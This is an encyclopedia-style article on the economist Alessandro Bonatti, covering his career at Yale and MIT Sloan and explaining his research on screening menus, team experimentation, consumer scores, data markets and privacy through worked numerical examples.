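# Alessandro Bonatti: His Career and His Research on Information, Data Markets and Language Model Pricing

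## Training at Yale, career at MIT Sloan, and the basic theory of menus

Alessandro Bonatti is an economic theorist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, where he holds the John Norris Maguire chair in applied economics. Much of his research concerns private information, meaning what one party to a deal knows and the other does not. In the standard case, a buyer knows how much a product is worth to her and the seller can only guess. Bonatti has studied how firms set prices when facing such buyers, how they pay and organize people whose work they cannot fully observe, and how they buy, sell and use data about consumers. MIT Sloan's faculty profile, *Alessandro Bonatti*, places him between game theory, the formal study of competition and cooperation, and industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and set prices.

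### From Naples to MIT

Bonatti earned his first degree, a laurea in economics, summa cum laude from the University of Naples Federico II in January 2003. At Yale, he earned a master's degree in 2005, an M.Phil. in 2006 and a Ph.D. with distinction in May 2009. According to his curriculum vitae (Bonatti 2022), his dissertation was titled "Essays on Learning, Price Discrimination, and Competition", and his committee members were Dirk Bergemann, Johannes Hörner and Benjamin Polak. Yale awarded the dissertation the George Trimis Prize for a distinguished dissertation. According to the 2017 MIT News profile *Modeling innovation*, the thesis dealt with the kind of dynamic pricing that firms like Netflix use.

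He joined MIT Sloan as an assistant professor in 2009 and has stayed there, apart from a semester at Yale's Cowles Foundation in 2011 and another at the Toulouse School of Economics in 2016. He became an associate professor in 2014, received tenure in 2016 and became a full professor in 2022. Four of his papers appeared in 2011, the start of what he called a "wave". One, on brand-specific tastes for quality, won the Paul Geroski Best Paper Award of the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2012.

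Bonatti's collaboration with Bergemann, his thesis adviser, began with a 2011 paper on targeted advertising and has continued throughout his career. By July 2022 the two had written six of the sixteen publications on Bonatti's list, some with a third or fourth author, and they held a joint National Science Foundation grant from 2020 to 2023. They mostly study who sells data, who buys it, and how it affects prices. In 2025 they began working on the pricing of large language models with Alex Smolin, an economist who had already written with them on the sale of information. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) and other papers on the subject now cite that work. Hörner, who was also on Bonatti's thesis committee, became a coauthor too, with three papers on effort and learning. Bonatti's web page also features recent work without either of them, including a theory of privacy with Yunhao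 Huang and J. Miguel Villas-Boas.

### Teaching, editing and outside roles

At MIT Bonatti has taught game theory and business economics to MBA students, and industrial organization to doctoral students in the economics department.

His editorial posts have changed since his 2022 curriculum vitae. He edited the *Journal of Industrial Economics* from 2019 to 2022 and became a coeditor of the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2022. He has since left the RAND post, as the journal's board list no longer includes him. His MIT Sloan profile and the American Economic Association's *Editors* page now list him as a coeditor of the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, where he had been an associate editor since 2020. The MIT Sloan profile also lists him as an associate editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

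Outside MIT, he has been a research fellow of the Center for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, since 2016 and a fellow of the Luohan Academy since 2021. The academy studies the digital economy and has its address in an Alibaba business park in Hangzhou. Its page *Alessandro Bonatti* lists online advertising and pricing strategies among his fields. The consultancy Keystone lists him as an expert.

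### The Mussa-Rosen model of screening

Bonatti told MIT News that modeling an organization is like taking an X-ray of it, because "the core mechanism can't be understood if it has 55 moving parts." His work on pricing and data builds on a model with about four moving parts, which Mussa and Rosen set out in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) to explain why a firm with market power sells a whole product line and how it prices each version.

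A seller offers versions of a product that differ in quality, q, to many buyers, each of whom wants one unit. A buyer's value, w, is what one unit of quality is worth to that buyer, so buying quality q at price p gives a surplus of wq − p. Making quality q costs the seller C(q), and each further increase in quality costs more than the last. The seller knows how values are distributed but not which buyer has which value, so it can only post a menu of quality and price pairs and let buyers choose. Designing the menu so that buyers' choices reveal their values is called screening. *Screening and Segmenting* (2024), a recent treatment, uses the same surplus formula and includes in every menu the option of zero quality at a price of zero, so that nobody has to buy.

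An example with two buyers shows most of the logic. One buyer values each unit of quality at 2 and the other at 3, and quality q costs the seller q²/2. The most value is created when the last bit of quality costs exactly what it is worth to the buyer, which happens at quality 2 for the first buyer and quality 3 for the second. A seller who could tell the buyers apart would make those two versions and charge their full worth, 4 and 9. After costs of 2 and 4.5, profit would be 6.5.

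If the seller posts those two offers for anyone to take, the plan fails. The value-3 buyer gains nothing from the premium version at 9 but gains 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 from the basic version at 4, so that buyer chooses the basic one. The seller can improve on this in two ways.

| Menu | Value-2 buyer takes | Value-3 buyer takes | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 at 4, quality 3 at 9 | Quality 2 at 4 | Quality 2 at 4 | 4 |
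| Quality 2 at 4, quality 3 at 7 | Quality 2 at 4 | Quality 3 at 7 | 4.5 |
| Quality 1 at 2, quality 3 at 8 | Quality 1 at 2 | Quality 3 at 8 | 5 |

Cutting the premium price to 7 brings the value-3 buyer back, because the premium version now leaves a surplus of 2, the same as the basic one. (Ties are resolved in the seller's favor, since an arbitrarily small discount would break them.) The menu is then incentive compatible, meaning that no buyer prefers an item meant for another. The value-3 buyer's surplus of 2 is an information rent, the surplus a seller must leave to buyers because it cannot observe their values.

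The last row shows Mussa and Rosen's main point, that the seller deliberately makes the basic version worse. At quality 2, the last small increment of basic quality costs the seller exactly what the value-2 buyer pays for it, so trimming it barely reduces profit from that buyer. Yet each unit trimmed makes the basic version less tempting to the value-3 buyer and lets the seller raise the premium price by one. The seller keeps trimming until the two effects balance, at quality 1. The information rent falls from 2 to 1 and profit rises to 5. The premium buyer still gets the right quality, but the basic buyer gets too little, and half a unit of value is lost compared with what a seller able to recognize its customers would create. With two value-3 buyers for every value-2 buyer, trimming raises profit all the way to zero quality, so the seller drops the basic version altogether.

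### Virtual value

With many different values, the seller has to weigh this trade-off at every point of the distribution. Let F(w) be the share of buyers whose value is at most w, and f(w) the density of buyers at w. Incentive compatibility has two consequences. Quality cannot fall as value rises, because a buyer who cares more about quality never settles for less of it than a buyer who cares less. The second consequence concerns rents. A buyer whose value is a small amount h above w can always take the item meant for w, and gets h × q(w) more out of it than the buyer at w does. Surplus therefore has to climb at rate q(w), and a buyer's information rent is the sum of all the qualities sold to buyers with lower values:

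rent(w) = ∫ q(s) ds, taken over all values s below w.

Now suppose the seller gives one more unit of quality to the buyers in a narrow band of width h around w. There are f(w)h of them, and each pays about w more. But the rent of every buyer above the band goes up by h, and those buyers make up a share 1 − F(w) of the population. The seller gains w f(w)h and gives up (1 − F(w))h. Dividing by the number of buyers in the band leaves

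virtual value = w − (1 − F(w))/f(w).

Virtual value is the buyer's value less a correction for the information rent that serving this buyer creates for higher-value buyers. Mussa and Rosen call it marginal revenue, by analogy with the ordinary monopolist who must lower the price on every unit to sell one more. Ellison (2022), in *Price Discrimination*, lecture slides for the same doctoral course that Bonatti has taught at MIT, derives the expression differently, by substituting the rent formula into the seller's expected profit and integrating by parts. Expected profit then becomes the average, over all buyers, of virtual value times quality minus cost, with no interaction between buyers. This makes the concept useful because the seller can solve the problem one value at a time, treating each buyer's virtual value as if it were the buyer's actual value.

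If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(w) = w and f(w) = 1, so the virtual value is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. It is 1 for a buyer with value 1, 0.5 for a buyer with value 0.75, zero for a buyer with value 0.5, and negative for buyers with lower values.

If a product comes in one quality and costs nothing to make, such as a copy of a file, total value is highest when every buyer with a positive value gets it. The seller serves only buyers with a positive virtual value, which means charging a price of 1/2. Half the population buys, profit is 1/4 and buyers keep a total surplus of 1/8. Another 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 go without the product.

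Lowering the price from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the seller's profit. The seller would gain 0.04 from the additional tenth of the population that buys, but would lose 0.05 in total by charging existing buyers 0.1 less each.

The seller also has no reason to offer these buyers a cheaper, inferior version. If the seller adds a half-quality file at 0.20, it attracts buyers from 0.4 up. To keep buyers above 1/2 on the full version, the seller has to cut its price to 0.45, and profit falls from 0.25 to 0.245. Firms do sell deliberately damaged goods. Ellison takes two examples from Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee: Intel's 486SX processor was a 486DX with the math coprocessor disabled, and IBM's slower laser printer was the faster one with an extra chip that made it wait. But when cost is zero and values scale in proportion to quality, as here, damaging a good does not raise profit, so explaining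 the practice requires a different pattern of tastes.

When costs rise with quality, the seller again offers a product line. With cost q²/2 as before, the seller should add quality until marginal cost, q, reaches the virtual value. A buyer with value w above 1/2 therefore gets quality 2w − 1, where the value-maximizing quality would be w, and buyers below 1/2 still get nothing. The price list that produces these choices is p(q) = q/2 + q²/4. Someone with value 0.75 picks quality 0.5, pays 0.3125 and keeps a surplus of 0.0625, while the buyer at the top gets full quality 1 for 0.75. A buyer at 0.4 would value a small amount of quality at more than it costs to make. But for each unit sold to such buyers, the seller would collect 0.4 and give up 0.6 to buyers with higher values, so serving them would lower its profit at any quality.

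Calculating the best menu one value at a time works only if virtual values rise with w, and they may fall where the density of buyers drops steeply. The seller would then want to give a higher-value buyer less quality than a lower-value one, which incentive compatibility rules out. Mussa and Rosen show that the best menu in that case sells a single version to a range of buyers, a solution they call bunching. A ratio (1 − F(w))/f(w) that falls as w rises is enough to ensure that virtual values rise. This holds for evenly spread values, where the ratio is 1 − w.

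The file example also shows how much private information is worth. A seller who could see every buyer's value would charge each one exactly that, doubling profit from 1/4 to 1/2 and leaving buyers with nothing. Ellison's slides include a result that Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris published in 2015, which shows that a seller's data about buyers can also help them, depending on which data the seller has. If the seller can sort buyers into groups but not identify individuals, some ways of sorting make a low price just as profitable as a high one in groups with many low-value buyers. Profit can then stay at 1/4 while buyers' surplus rises from 1/8 to as much as 1/4.

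In the basic theory, each buyer knows w from the start and buys once. The title of Bonatti's dissertation includes both learning and price discrimination, and his first papers studied situations in which people find out what something is worth only by trying it.

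## Learning and incentives over time, 2011 to 2020

In a dynamic game, players act repeatedly and learn from what happens. Each action affects both today's payoff and what people will believe later. For instance, a low price brings in less money now, but more customers may learn that the product is good. Economists call players myopic if they ignore the effect of their actions on later beliefs.

The simplest case has only one strategic player, a monopolist. Bonatti's *Menu Pricing and Learning* (2011) extends the Mussa-Rosen model to a product whose quality nobody knows at first. Each sale reveals information about quality, so the firm starts with low prices and sells more than would maximize current profit. Prices rise after good news, which increases every buyer's willingness to pay, but most of all for those who value quality most. Information rents grow with that gap. The firm may then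 stop serving buyers with negative virtual values, even if the product is good, because it served them only for the information their purchases generated. Bonatti's example is Netflix's DVD rental service, which went from two plans at $12 to $20 a month in 2002 to eight at $5 to $48 in 2005. The model assumes that the firm and all its customers see everyone's experience with the product.

### Why teams put off work

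With several players, each can also wait for the others to do the learning. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), this free-riding leads to too little experimentation. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies the problem in a team with a joint project that may be impossible. Members cannot see each other's effort, and one success ends the project and rewards everybody. If the project is feasible, success arrives randomly at a rate that rises with the team's total effort. The cost of effort is linear, so each additional hour of work adds the same cost.

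In one example, two people work on a project that has a 1/2 chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, one person working full time would take a year on average to succeed. Success is worth 1 to each of them, a year of full-time work costs 1/4, and both discount the future at 10% a year.

The longer the two work without success, the less likely they think it is that their project is feasible. Suppose they start with a belief of 1/2 and have done enough work that a feasible project would have succeeded by now half the time. Half of the feasible projects would then be finished and none of the impossible ones, so if theirs is still unfinished, the chance that it is feasible has dropped to 1/3.

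Success is worth 2 to the pair together, so both should work full time until this chance falls to 1/8, when the expected return on a year of work, 2 × 1/8, equals its cost. But each member counts only a personal reward of 1, and so has no reason to work once the chance is below 1/4. The team therefore gives up too early, which is ordinary free-riding.

The members also work too slowly before that point. Let p be the current chance that the project is feasible, c the cost of effort, r the discount rate, n the number of members and u the effort of each. A member who puts off a small piece of work delays a net gain of p − c, which costs r(p − c) per unit of time. In the meantime one of the others may succeed, which happens at rate p(n − 1)u, and then the member gets the reward without ever paying c. If the others worked very hard, everyone would prefer to wait, and if they did nothing, everyone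 would prefer to start. In equilibrium the cost and benefit of waiting are equal, r(p − c) = cp(n − 1)u, which gives

u = r(1/c − 1/p)/(n − 1).

In the example, each person works 20% of full time at the start, 10% once p has fallen to 1/3, and less and less as p approaches 1/4 without reaching it. Bonatti and Hörner found more generally that collaboration dwindles but does not stop until the project succeeds. They also found that larger teams take longer. In the example, total effort at the start is 40% of one full-time job in a team of two, 30% in a team of three and 25% in a team of five.

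A deadline helps because it stops members from putting off work. Just before the deadline, they can no longer wait for a colleague to succeed later, so a member who still puts the chance above 1/4 works full time. If the deadline comes after about 0.44 years, or a little over five months, the same reasoning applies from the first day, and both members work full time throughout. With a longer deadline, they would start slowly.

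| Who works on the project | Chance of success within 0.44 years | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Two people doing what is best for the pair | 29% | 43% |
| Two people acting separately, no deadline | 8% | 33% |
| Two people acting separately, deadline at 0.44 years | 29% | 29% |
| One person alone | 18% | 33% |

The deadline makes eventual success a bit less likely, but it brings success forward enough that each member's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.194 to 0.197. The deadline works only if the team abandons the project when time runs out, even though the chance that the project is feasible is still 0.29 and both members would like to continue.

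Bonatti and Hörner found that closer monitoring, unlike a deadline, does not necessarily help. If colleagues could see a member slacking off, they would realize that less work had gone into the project than planned, so its lack of success would discourage them less. They would stay more optimistic and work harder later, which rewards the slacker. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, Bonatti and Hörner (2016) studied players who learn from public breakdowns instead of successes, and found that making actions visible does improve welfare in that case. When these players cannot see each other's actions, they choose at random when to stop and end up with different beliefs.

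The steady decline in effort depends on the linear costs and on how success arrives. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studied a similar team whose costs rise with the square of effort, and found that its members always increase their effort just before the deadline. He also considered projects in which each bit of work makes the next more likely to succeed, which gives members a reason to start early. Georgiadis (2014), in *Projects and Team Dynamics*, found that when a project advances gradually, people work harder the closer they are to finishing. *Collaborating* also assumes that everyone learns of a success immediately. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and deadlines*, let partners hide their successes, and found that as the deadline approaches, successful partners keep quiet so that the others stay motivated.

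"The Politics of Compromise", which Bonatti wrote with Heikki Rantakari, was the lead article in an issue of the *American Economic Review* in 2016. It studies an organization whose members develop competing projects and must then agree on one. A project designed to please colleagues is easier to get adopted, but the person developing it has less reason to work hard.

### What a retraction does to a reputation

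With Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Krieger, Bonatti also measured how beliefs respond to bad news. According to MIT News, they compared citations to all the work of scientists who had published papers between 1977 and 2007 that were later retracted with citations to the work of similar scientists without a retraction. The scientists' other papers lost about 10% of their citations, or 20% if the retraction involved misconduct. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) repeats these figures. Azoulay et al. (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, interpret the drop as a sign that readers concluded the earlier work had been mediocre all along. Eminent scientists lost more than others, but only in cases of misconduct. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, had estimated a citation loss of 6.9% a year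 for each earlier paper, and none when authors reported the error themselves. Accusations may matter less than retractions, since *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (2025) found no significant change in citations after accusations of scientific misconduct.

### Firms that learn about rivals from prices

*Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2017) studies a new market in which firms can try to influence what their rivals believe about them. Each firm knows its own production cost but not its rivals' costs. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price equals a constant minus total output, plus random demand shocks. Each firm sees the price but not its rivals' output. Learning takes time because a low price could result from efficient rivals producing a lot or from weak demand.

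Suppose the constant is 100 and two firms have unit costs of 20 and 40. If they knew each other's costs, each would produce

(100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)/3,

which is 33.3 for the efficient firm and 13.3 for the other, at a price of 53.3. Each firm produces less when its rival's cost is lower, so each would like its rival to think it efficient. It can encourage that belief by producing more than maximizes current profit. The price falls, the rival infers that it faces a low-cost competitor, and the rival cuts back.

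Rivals anticipate this overproduction and correct for it, so on average it doesn't mislead them. But a firm that stopped overproducing would look less efficient than it is, so all of them continue. As long as the expected average cost is below the constant in the demand curve, expected output is higher and the expected price lower than if every firm knew all the costs. The price then tends to rise as the firms become surer of each other's costs and extra output does less to change beliefs. Consumers are better off throughout than if the firms had known all the costs from the start.

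The extra output also differs across firms. Bonatti and his coauthors write a firm's output as

output = α × own cost + β × public estimate of average cost + δ,

where α is negative and all three coefficients change over time. Learning alone would make output more sensitive to cost. With two myopic firms, α would start at −1/2 and move toward −1, because a high-cost firm increasingly expects its rival to have noticed its weakness and to produce more. The wish to influence beliefs increases the sensitivity further, since extra output costs an efficient firm less and it gains more when the rival retreats. This second effect fades with time. In a long enough market, sensitivity to cost therefore peaks somewhere in the middle. The efficient firm in the example ends up producing 20 units more than its rival, but its lead may be even larger for a while. Because more of the production then takes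 place where it is cheapest, industry profits can temporarily exceed their full-information level if firms are patient and average margins are thin.

In the long run, output converges to what the firms would choose if they knew all the costs, although with more than two firms each learns only its rivals' average cost. The average is enough because demand is linear and each firm's unit cost is constant. The model also needs normally distributed costs and symmetric firms, and an equilibrium of this kind does not exist if the incentive to influence beliefs is too strong. The most important assumption is that costs are specific to each firm. If all firms shared the same unknown cost, a firm that looked efficient would lead its rivals to believe they were efficient too and to expand, so firms would hold back output at first. The authors compare their results with a study by Ulrich Doraszelski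 and colleagues of a newly deregulated British electricity market, in which prices started low, rose and eventually settled down. The results match only partly, because prices there also went through a later decline that the model is unlikely to produce.

### Consumer scores

Consumers can also act strategically toward the firms they buy from. Data brokers sell scores that summarize what a person has bought and might pay, such as the "Customer Lifetime Value" that firms use to target prices and service. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2019), Bonatti and Cisternas asked what happens when sellers set prices using a score built from past purchases. Their earlier draft, *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (2017), sets out the model. A consumer meets one seller after another. Buying q units at price p gives her a surplus of (θ − p)q − q²/2, where θ is her willingness to pay, which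 only she knows and which drifts over time. The sellers have no production costs. A consumer who considers only the current purchase buys θ − p units, so a seller's best price is half its expected value of θ.

The score can only hurt consumers who do not know about it. Suppose half of them have a θ of 8 and half a θ of 12. A seller without data charges everyone 5, earns 25 per consumer and leaves an average surplus of 14.5. A seller with perfect data charges the first group 4 and the second 6. It earns 26 per consumer, and average surplus falls to 13.

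A consumer with a θ of 10 who does know would, without a score, buy 5 units at a price of 5, for a surplus of 12.5. Suppose that each unit she buys today raises the next seller's price by 0.2, and that she expects to buy 5 units from that seller. Each unit today then costs her an extra 1 tomorrow, so her demand drops from 10 − p to 9 − p. In response, today's seller cuts its price to 4.5. She buys 4.5 units, and her surplus today rises to about 14.6. The next seller knows that consumers hold back and allows for it, so it still charges 5 on average.

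Bonatti and Cisternas therefore find that data collection can benefit consumers, especially those with a high average willingness to pay, who get the discount on many units. These consumers also have the most to lose from a high score, so they hold back the most on purchases, which then reveal less about θ. Firms can limit this loss of information by committing to a score that gives old purchases more weight than an optimal forecast would. Prices then react less to a new purchase, so consumers hold back less, and the score becomes more useful for setting prices even though it makes poorer use of its data.

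Sellers charge more when consumers cannot see their scores. A consumer who can see her score recognizes when a price is too high for it and buys less. If the score is hidden, she has to infer it from the price. A high price then suggests that her score is high and that future prices will be high too. She expects to buy little later, so she has less reason to keep her score low by buying less now. Her demand becomes less sensitive to price, which allows sellers to charge more. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), an article for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Bonatti and Cisternas point out that people who know about hidden scores can be worse off than people who have never heard of them. They conclude that awareness and transparency need to go together.

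These results assume that each seller is a monopolist that meets the consumer only once, so no competitor can undercut a price based on a high score. The model also leaves out any benefits of data, such as better recommendations, to isolate the harm from price discrimination.

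## Selling information and using consumer data, 2011 to 2026

A firm that builds consumer scores must also decide what to sell and how much to charge. Bonatti and Bergemann first studied such questions through advertising, in *Targeting in Advertising Markets* (2011). In their model, better targeting means an ad reaches more of the people who might want the product. They found that as targeting improves, the price of advertising first rises and then falls, because each slot becomes more valuable to the firms that want it but fewer firms compete for the same audience. In the model, offline media, which target poorly, lose revenue as people spend more time online. The model treats advertising as informative, as the Federal Trade Commission economist David Balan (2010) noted in a conference discussion, so more matches between consumers and products always make society better off. It leaves out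 ads that merely persuade.

In *Selling Cookies* (2015), a data provider charges advertisers a fixed price for each consumer they look up. An advertiser can buy data on its best prospects, to spend more on them, or on its worst, to avoid wasting money. It does not look up the consumers in between, because a guess based on the average is good enough for them. Bergemann and Bonatti found that the price of data falls as the database covers more people and rises when several sellers each hold part of the data. In this model an advertiser learns a consumer's value exactly or not at all, so the provider cannot choose how much each lookup reveals.

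### Selling partial information

In *The Design and Price of Information*, which Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin published in 2018, the seller decides what to reveal. The seller offers experiments, which in this theory are rules that produce signals about an unknown state of the world. One example is a credit check that flags some risky borrowers. Buyers pay before they see the signal, and they differ in what they already believe. The seller cannot observe these beliefs, so it screens buyers by offering a menu of experiments.

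Information is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. Suppose a lender earns 1 for lending to a borrower who will repay or refusing one who will default, and nothing otherwise. Half of all lenders are cautious and think the probability of repayment is 0.4, while the other half are optimistic and think it is 0.8. Without data, a cautious lender refuses and expects to be right 60% of the time, while an optimistic one lends and expects to be right 80% of the time. A full report would make both right every time, so it is worth 0.4 to the cautious lender and 0.2 to the optimistic one. The seller earns an average of 0.2 per lender whether it charges 0.4 and serves only the cautious lenders or charges 0.2 and serves everyone.

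Now the seller adds a cheaper report that flags half of the borrowers who would default and never flags one who would repay.

| Report | Worth to a cautious lender | Worth to an optimistic lender | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Partial | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The optimistic lender buys the partial report because it prevents half of the bad loans. If the cautious lender used the partial report and lent to everyone it didn't flag, that lender would gain 0.4 from good borrowers it used to refuse but lose 0.3 on bad ones the report missed. The partial report is therefore worth only 0.1 to the cautious lender, which gains nothing by switching to it at that price. If indifferent lenders again choose the option the seller prefers, revenue rises to 0.25 per lender.

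In the Mussa-Rosen model, selling a basic version always creates an information rent. A seller of information can avoid this rent by choosing which mistakes to leave in. Random errors would not work as well. A report that was wrong equally often about good and bad borrowers, but accurate enough for optimistic lenders to buy, would be worth 0.2 more to cautious lenders than to optimistic ones. To keep cautious lenders buying the full report, the seller would have to cut the full report's price to 0.2, and would earn no more than with a single product.

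In their survey *Markets for Information* (2018), Bergemann and Bonatti describe the general result that a seller facing a single buyer with unknown beliefs should never degrade information by adding unbiased noise. With two states and two possible actions, the best menu has at most two versions, however many different beliefs buyers may hold. They compare this with a service from the credit bureau Equifax that checks for new debts between a loan's approval and its closing. Equifax sold it in three versions, which differed in how many kinds of warning the lender received.

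The theory assumes that buyers know how good an experiment is before they pay. Kenneth Arrow raised the problem of verifying information before buying it in 1962. The survey sets this problem aside, though it notes that advertisers can judge data over time by the sales it brings.

The case against noise also weakens when buyers compete, because a report's value then depends on who else has it. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in 1986 that a seller of financial information may want to give each trader a differently distorted version, since trading on identical information would reveal it through market prices. Bonatti has worked on this kind of problem with Munther Dahleh, Thibaut Horel and Amir Nouripour in "Selling Information in Competitive Environments" (2024). "Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination" (2023), by Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, deals with players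 whose private information the designer must first elicit.

### Why personal data is cheap

In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) study an intermediary that pays consumers for their data and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. Consumers also see the pooled data, which helps them judge how much they will like the product.

The model centers on the data externality, the effect of one person's data on what can be inferred about other people. If many consumers have similar tastes, the producer can use the others' data to predict what any one of them will pay. Refusing to share her own data then protects a consumer very little, so she will agree to share it for a very small payment.

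The payment follows from a short calculation. A consumer's surplus takes the same form as in the model of consumer scores, with w as her willingness to pay. Let G be the amount of variation in w that the data explains. If the price stays fixed, being able to buy more when w is high and less when it is low raises her average surplus by G/2. If the producer sees the same data and adjusts the price, she keeps only G/8 of this. The producer's knowledge therefore costs her 3G/8, while raising the producer's profit by G/4. Since she can withhold only her own signal, the intermediary has to pay her just

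payment = 3/8 × (G with everyone's signals − G without hers).

For example, suppose everyone has the same unknown taste, with a variance of 1, and each person has one signal of it with a noise variance of 1. Nine signals leave a variance of 0.10 and eight leave 0.11, so a ninth person's refusal would hardly affect what the producer knows.

| People sharing data | Loss to each before payment | Payment to each | Producer pays in total |
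|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 0.138 | 0.004 | 2.025 |

A single person receives full compensation, which is more than the producer would pay, so no trade takes place. With nine people, each loses 0.138 and receives 0.004. The intermediary pays them less than 0.04 in total, which is less than it would pay two people, and collects over 2 from the producer. The losses in the table already account for what people learn from each other's signals. If the signals were much noisier, people could learn enough to gain overall.

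The externality can also prevent useful exchanges. Suppose people's needs for a medical treatment are unrelated, but they all misjudge their needs in the same way. Pooling their data would reveal the common error and could help everyone. But the producer could learn nothing about a person who refused from other people's data, so each person would demand full compensation, and the intermediary could not make a profit.

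Bergemann and colleagues also found that the intermediary earns more by removing names from the data. Identifying people lets the producer set personal prices, but it raises the compensation consumers require by more than the producer would pay for the names. They suggest this is one reason personalized prices are less common than many people expected. If the data are anonymous and errors are independent across people, total payments to consumers stay below a fixed limit as more people take part, while the intermediary's profit keeps growing.

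These low payments depend on each person expecting the others to agree. An intermediary that had to persuade people one at a time would have to compensate the first person fully, although its profit per person would approach the same level in a large market. The model has only one intermediary and one producer, and it assumes cash payments, whereas Google and Facebook mostly compensate users with free services. Bonatti and his coauthors argue that adding such services would complicate the model without removing the externality.

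### How a platform's data can raise prices

Large platforms sell access to selected consumers and rarely hand over their data. In their survey, Bergemann and Bonatti call this an indirect sale of information, and they put predictions made by artificial intelligence in the same category. Bergemann and Bonatti (2023) study how selling access to consumers affects the prices of the advertised products. Their paper, *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2024.

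The platform in the model runs managed advertising campaigns. Each seller gives the platform a budget, and the platform decides which consumer sees which product. Sellers also have their own websites, where some consumers shop without using the platform. A platform user who sees an ad can also buy from the seller's site, which economists call showrooming. To make a sale on the platform, the seller must therefore offer the consumer at least as much surplus there as on its own site.

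The effect on prices appears even with one seller. The example uses the value-2 and value-3 buyers from the Mussa-Rosen example, with the same production costs. On the platform, the seller knows which buyer is which and shows each one a single product. The value-2 buyer sees quality 2 at a price of 4, and the value-3 buyer sees quality 3. On its own site, the seller has to post the same menu for all buyers.

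| Share of buyers on the platform | Basic version on the seller's site | Price of quality 3 in both places | Surplus of a value-3 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 1 at 2 | 8 | 1 |
| One third | Quality 0.5 at 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| One half | Not offered | 9 | 0 |

Because of showrooming, a better basic version on the site also raises the information rent of value-3 buyers on the platform. As more buyers join the platform, this extra rent stays the same, but fewer value-2 buyers are left on the site to pay for the basic version. The seller therefore lowers the quality of the basic version and then removes it. The premium price rises on both the site and the platform, even though value-2 buyers on the platform now get a better product than before.

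With many sellers, the platform also gains power over where people shop. Users know that it advertises the brand that suits them best, and looking elsewhere takes at least a little effort, so they consider only that brand. A seller that refuses to buy a campaign loses every shopper on the platform, including those who would have liked its products most. This lets the platform charge sellers almost everything they earn there, less some compensation for the worse menus on their own sites.

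With prices held fixed, consumers gain from the better matches, and on average they do better on the platform than off it. But all of them become worse off as the platform grows. Adding sellers improves matches, but once there are many, each seller knows that its visitors must like its products a lot, and consumer surplus falls.

Bergemann and Bonatti consider two remedies. The platform could show free links to the offers on every seller's own site, which would let users compare them and would lower prices both on the platform and on the sellers' sites. Or it could target ads at groups of people who rank the brands in the same order, without telling sellers how much each person would pay. Consumers would gain from this too, although the quality of products sold on the platform would fall. Both remedies reduce advertising revenue in the main model, so the platform has little reason to adopt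 them on its own.

The model takes the size of its single platform as given and assumes that the platform shows each person one perfectly chosen ad and that sellers pay a fixed budget. Amazon instead charges merchants a fee on each sale, so merchants may want customers to leave the site and buy from them directly.

The price result may depend less on how a platform sells its ads. In a 2022 talk summarized by the Luohan Academy, Bonatti presented a version of the model in which the platform auctioned its ads, and prices still rose as its database grew. Bonatti, Bergemann and Nicholas Wu later compared auctions with managed campaigns in "How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?" They found that managed campaigns earn the platform more than auctions that use the same kind of data, and that consumers also do better under managed campaigns with enough competition among advertisers.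 The three also wrote "Bidding with Budgets" (2025), about algorithms that bid on advertisers' behalf.

### When privacy helps consumers

Data about a person can lead to a higher price, a better recommendation or both. In *A Theory of the Effects of Privacy*, Bonatti, Huang and Villas-Boas (2025) look for a general way to tell whether people gain or lose when firms know more about them. Losing privacy makes a firm's estimates of different people more spread out but leaves the average estimate unchanged. Whether this helps or hurts people depends on how their payoff varies with the firm's estimate. Privacy is valuable if the payoff curve bends downward (is concave), because bad estimates then hurt more than good ones help, but people are better off without privacy if the curve bends upward.

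Their main example is health insurance. Suppose an illness costs 50 to treat, and half the population has a 10% risk of it while the other half has a 30% risk. Competing insurers that cannot tell people apart charge everyone 10. With genetic data, they charge the low-risk half 5 and the high-risk half 15. The average premium is the same, but a risk-averse person who does not yet know her risk prefers to pay 10 for certain. Privacy can also hurt consumers, because a firm that learns some groups are cheaper to serve than others may lower its average price.

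This approach measures welfare before people know their own type. Someone who already knew that her risk was 10% would want the insurer to know as well. The theory also covers only one kind of observer at a time, so it does not apply to a patient who wants her doctor, but not her insurer, to have her data.

Bonatti has studied specific privacy rules with Rossella Argenziano of the University of Essex. "Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers" (2023) models a consumer who buys first from a firm that collects data and then from another that uses it to set price and quality. She changes her first purchase to influence the second offer. Linking the two firms' data can still raise their combined profits, which helps explain why data markets exist even when consumers are wary. "Data Linkages and Privacy Regulation" compares three kinds of rules. Argenziano and Bonatti found that requiring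 consent always helps consumers, requiring transparency may help or hurt them, and limiting discriminatory offers hurts them. MIT Sloan's *Select Publications and Working Papers* lists this paper as forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.

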